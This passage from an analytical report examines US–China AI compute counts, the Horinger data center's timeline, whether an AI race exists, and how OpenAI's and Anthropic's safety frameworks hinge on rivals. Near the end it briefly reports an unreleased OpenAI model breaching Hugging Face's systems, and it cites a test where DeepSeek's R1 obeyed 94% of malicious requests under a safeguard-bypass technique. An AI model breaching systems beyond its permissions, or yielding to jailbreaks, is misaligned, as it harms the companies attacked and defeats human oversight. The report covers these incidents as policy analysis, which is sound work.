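The construction date at Horinger also helps show who was responding to whom. Epoch AI dates the start of land clearing to October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony. On October 17, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800. Huawei can't have cleared the land in response to a rule published nine days later. It might have expected the rule, but anyone claiming so would need separate evidence.

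The same dates also show that the U.S. rule was not a response to Horinger. Officials take months to draft a rule of that kind, so the land clearing can't have prompted it either.

Washington had first imposed broad controls on October 7, 2022, a year and a day before the clearing began. Huawei could have been responding to those. To find out whether it was, an analyst needs the date of the decision, which has to be inferred:

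Decision date = opening date − lead time

Epoch AI dates the start of the first building's operation to June 11, 2025. The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from decision to operation at 18 to 30 months, which would place the decision between December 2022 and December 2023. The land clearing rules out a decision after October 8, 2023. On these assumptions, Huawei decided to build after the first American controls.

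A small error in the estimated project length could reverse this result. The controls came 32 months before the building opened, so if Huawei took 33 months instead of 30, it decided to build before the controls existed. Satellite images can't distinguish a 30-month project from a 33-month one, because the extra months would be spent on meetings, surveys and land negotiations. Delays like the one at Ajman further widen the range of possible decision dates. A land-use approval or an investment agreement with the local government would be better evidence than any image.

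Huawei may also have made several decisions about the campus. Only two of its three zones got the cooling typical of AI work. Epoch AI infers that most of the site's chips are Ascend 910Cs, which *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists as a 2024 chip. So Huawei may have decided to build a campus in one year, to devote most of it to AI in another, and to fill it with a particular chip later still. Each decision could have been a response to a different event.

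Even a firm date wouldn't establish a company's motive, though it could rule out later events as the cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, less than two months after the first American controls, so a company that decided in early 2023 to build a large AI data center might have been reacting to the controls, to ChatGPT, or to customers who wanted to rent computers.

An analyst who compares only two sites can also decide the answer by choosing which two. Huawei began clearing the Horinger site nine months before Crusoe announced Stargate Abilene, so by that comparison China moved first. But Abilene is more than ten times as large, and neither company is known to have had the other's site in mind.

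Over a longer period, each side can point to an earlier step by the other. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper arguing for tighter controls, points out that China started its Made in China 2025 strategy and national chip investment fund years before the controls. Blablová and Rahman note that China's 2017 AI plan already named hardware as a weak point. Both facts count against the view that American controls created China's chip program. But Washington had restricted sales to Huawei since May 2019, so the 2022 rule was not the first American step either. The controls may also have accelerated a program they didn't start. To measure that effect, an analyst would need to know what China would have spent on chips without the controls, and no tally can show that.

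### Whether there is a race at all

Accusing the US or China of escalating an AI race assumes that both countries are in one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He argues that the real race is among mainly American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He adds that many people who promote the story of a US–China race gain from it through investments or looser regulation.

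Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, sets out the evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing AGI. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute, which the article describes as necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI. The article also cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that he wanted billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

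Centralized compute is a useful test because outsiders could partly check it from data on sites and owners. But the United States would fail it too, since the US government hasn't pooled its companies' chips. If competition between companies counts as a race in America, then statements by the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba that they want to build AGI also deserve some weight. As the article points out, their companies have far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

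Published plans are also imperfect evidence of what a government intends. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) largely agree with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but say only that China is not obviously racing "at any rate in public". They also question whether Washington is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened chip controls.

Other writers consider the contest real. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to lead in AI and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. It also cautions that the word "race" can mislead, because there is no point at which one side wins for good. The National Institute for Public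 Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. It also expects Chinese officials to ignore any AI treaty within China. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because China hasn't agreed to such a treaty.

Two analysts took positions between these camps in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). Chan thinks China's leaders take AI very seriously but care more about spreading it through the economy than about AGI. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, thinks that American politicians use the idea of a race mostly to justify policies, and that it is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

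Chip counts can't show whether China is racing to AGI. China has a small share of the world's compute, which could be because it isn't racing or because it is racing but American controls are holding it back. China's behavior when it can buy more chips is better evidence. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed the sales, and that remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested none had been sold. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have let companies buy the chips. One that wanted its own chip industry might block the purchases and accept slower progress. Meanwhile Chinese companies were renting chips abroad and buying smuggled ones, which suggests that the companies are in more of a hurry than the state.

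Graylin also thinks Washington is wrong to see the competition as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does. He prefers the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. He sees the United States chasing the stag (superintelligence) by itself while China collects hares (practical uses of AI), which is the worst position for the stag hunter. But the Stag Hunt assumes that a country can't catch the stag alone, and those who fear a race dispute this. They believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest without anyone's help.

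### Safety rules that depend on what a rival does

AI developers have made some of their own safety rules depend on claims about rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. A section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI adjust those safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

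OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said more briefly that the company "may adjust our requirements", and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line. A less noticed passage in the framework has no such conditions. Whenever OpenAI's safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, using any public evidence of their safeguards.

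OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the original commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification was that it would fall behind if it slowed down and others did not. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that in that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix titled "Commitments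 Related to Competitors".

The argument over whether Anthropic broke a promise resembles the one over Eisenhower's statement. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the same day, says that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have taken the policy as binding. The earlier text therefore allowed the change, even if the change disappointed people who had relied on the commitment.

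Counting compute could confirm very little of what these clauses require. OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. If the rival has released the model, testers can check both directly, without counting chips. For example, Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

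A tally is more relevant when the rival hasn't released the model. It might show that the rival has enough chips to have trained a dangerous system, but a company that relaxed its safeguards for that reason would be treating capacity as proof of a finished product, as McKenna did with Krupp's workshops. A tally is more useful for casting doubt on a claim, since it would be hard to believe that a developer had completed a very large training run if it plainly lacked the chips.

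Anthropic's reasoning depends on whether other developers would keep going if one of them stopped, and outsiders can't easily see that either. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause as costly, because it didn't know whether other labs had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks.

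Neither pause would necessarily affect a tally, because a company can use the idle chips to serve customers or run experiments. Even if Anthropic had stopped adding chips altogether for those six weeks, the effect would have been small. For a stock that doubles every nine months:

2^(1.4 months ÷ 9 months) ≈ 1.11

Anthropic would have had about 10% fewer chips than otherwise. That difference is well within the usual factor-of-1.5 uncertainty of outside estimates, so restraint on this scale is as hard to detect as escalation.

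OpenAI proposes that companies set common limits using a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It has published the perplexity trend for its own models, but the values come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom, and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that the values are hard to compare between labs.

### Whether published counts calm rivals or alarm them

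The best argument for publishing counts is that not knowing them is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments may disagree about which is stronger, and both may enter a conflict expecting to win. A count that both accept would remove some of that disagreement, but not the disagreement about what each country's models can do. Graylin puts the American lead at two to three months, Anthropic says it is at least several months, and Edelman has heard estimates from three to eighteen months.

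The use of these counts so far is less encouraging. In April 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said that China was "right behind us". He also lobbied President Trump that year to let Nvidia resume selling chips there. Blablová and Rahman answered him with figures. Huawei had reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia had legally delivered about a million chips to China. More than 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 had been trained on Western hardware.

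Such figures don't necessarily calm American fears. Anthropic, for example, cites an even wider gap, an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and argues for tighter controls to preserve it. People can use a large gap to argue for selling China fewer chips, just as they can use a small one to argue for selling it more.

The end of the missile gap also suggests that an accurate count may frighten the country that is behind, even if it reassures the one that is ahead. In October 1961 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. The count behind his speech was broadly right, but the United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Some historians think the public exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next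 year.

Errors in the counts could themselves cause escalation. Graylin recommends that the two countries start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, which works only if each can see what the other did. Epoch AI once raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36% because it changed its assumptions, not because Google had added chips. If a government mistook such a revision for a buildup and added chips in response, its rival would see a real increase and might match it.

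Published counts are probably most calming when they contradict a specific inflated claim, as a reliable count of German ships under construction could have done in 1909. They are more likely to cause alarm when a headline mixes existing hardware with hardware that might be built. Horinger, for example, had 81,000 H100e in operation in August 2026, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 for early 2028. The unconfirmed plan for 50 buildings would bring the total to 1.35 million. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the size of the campus.
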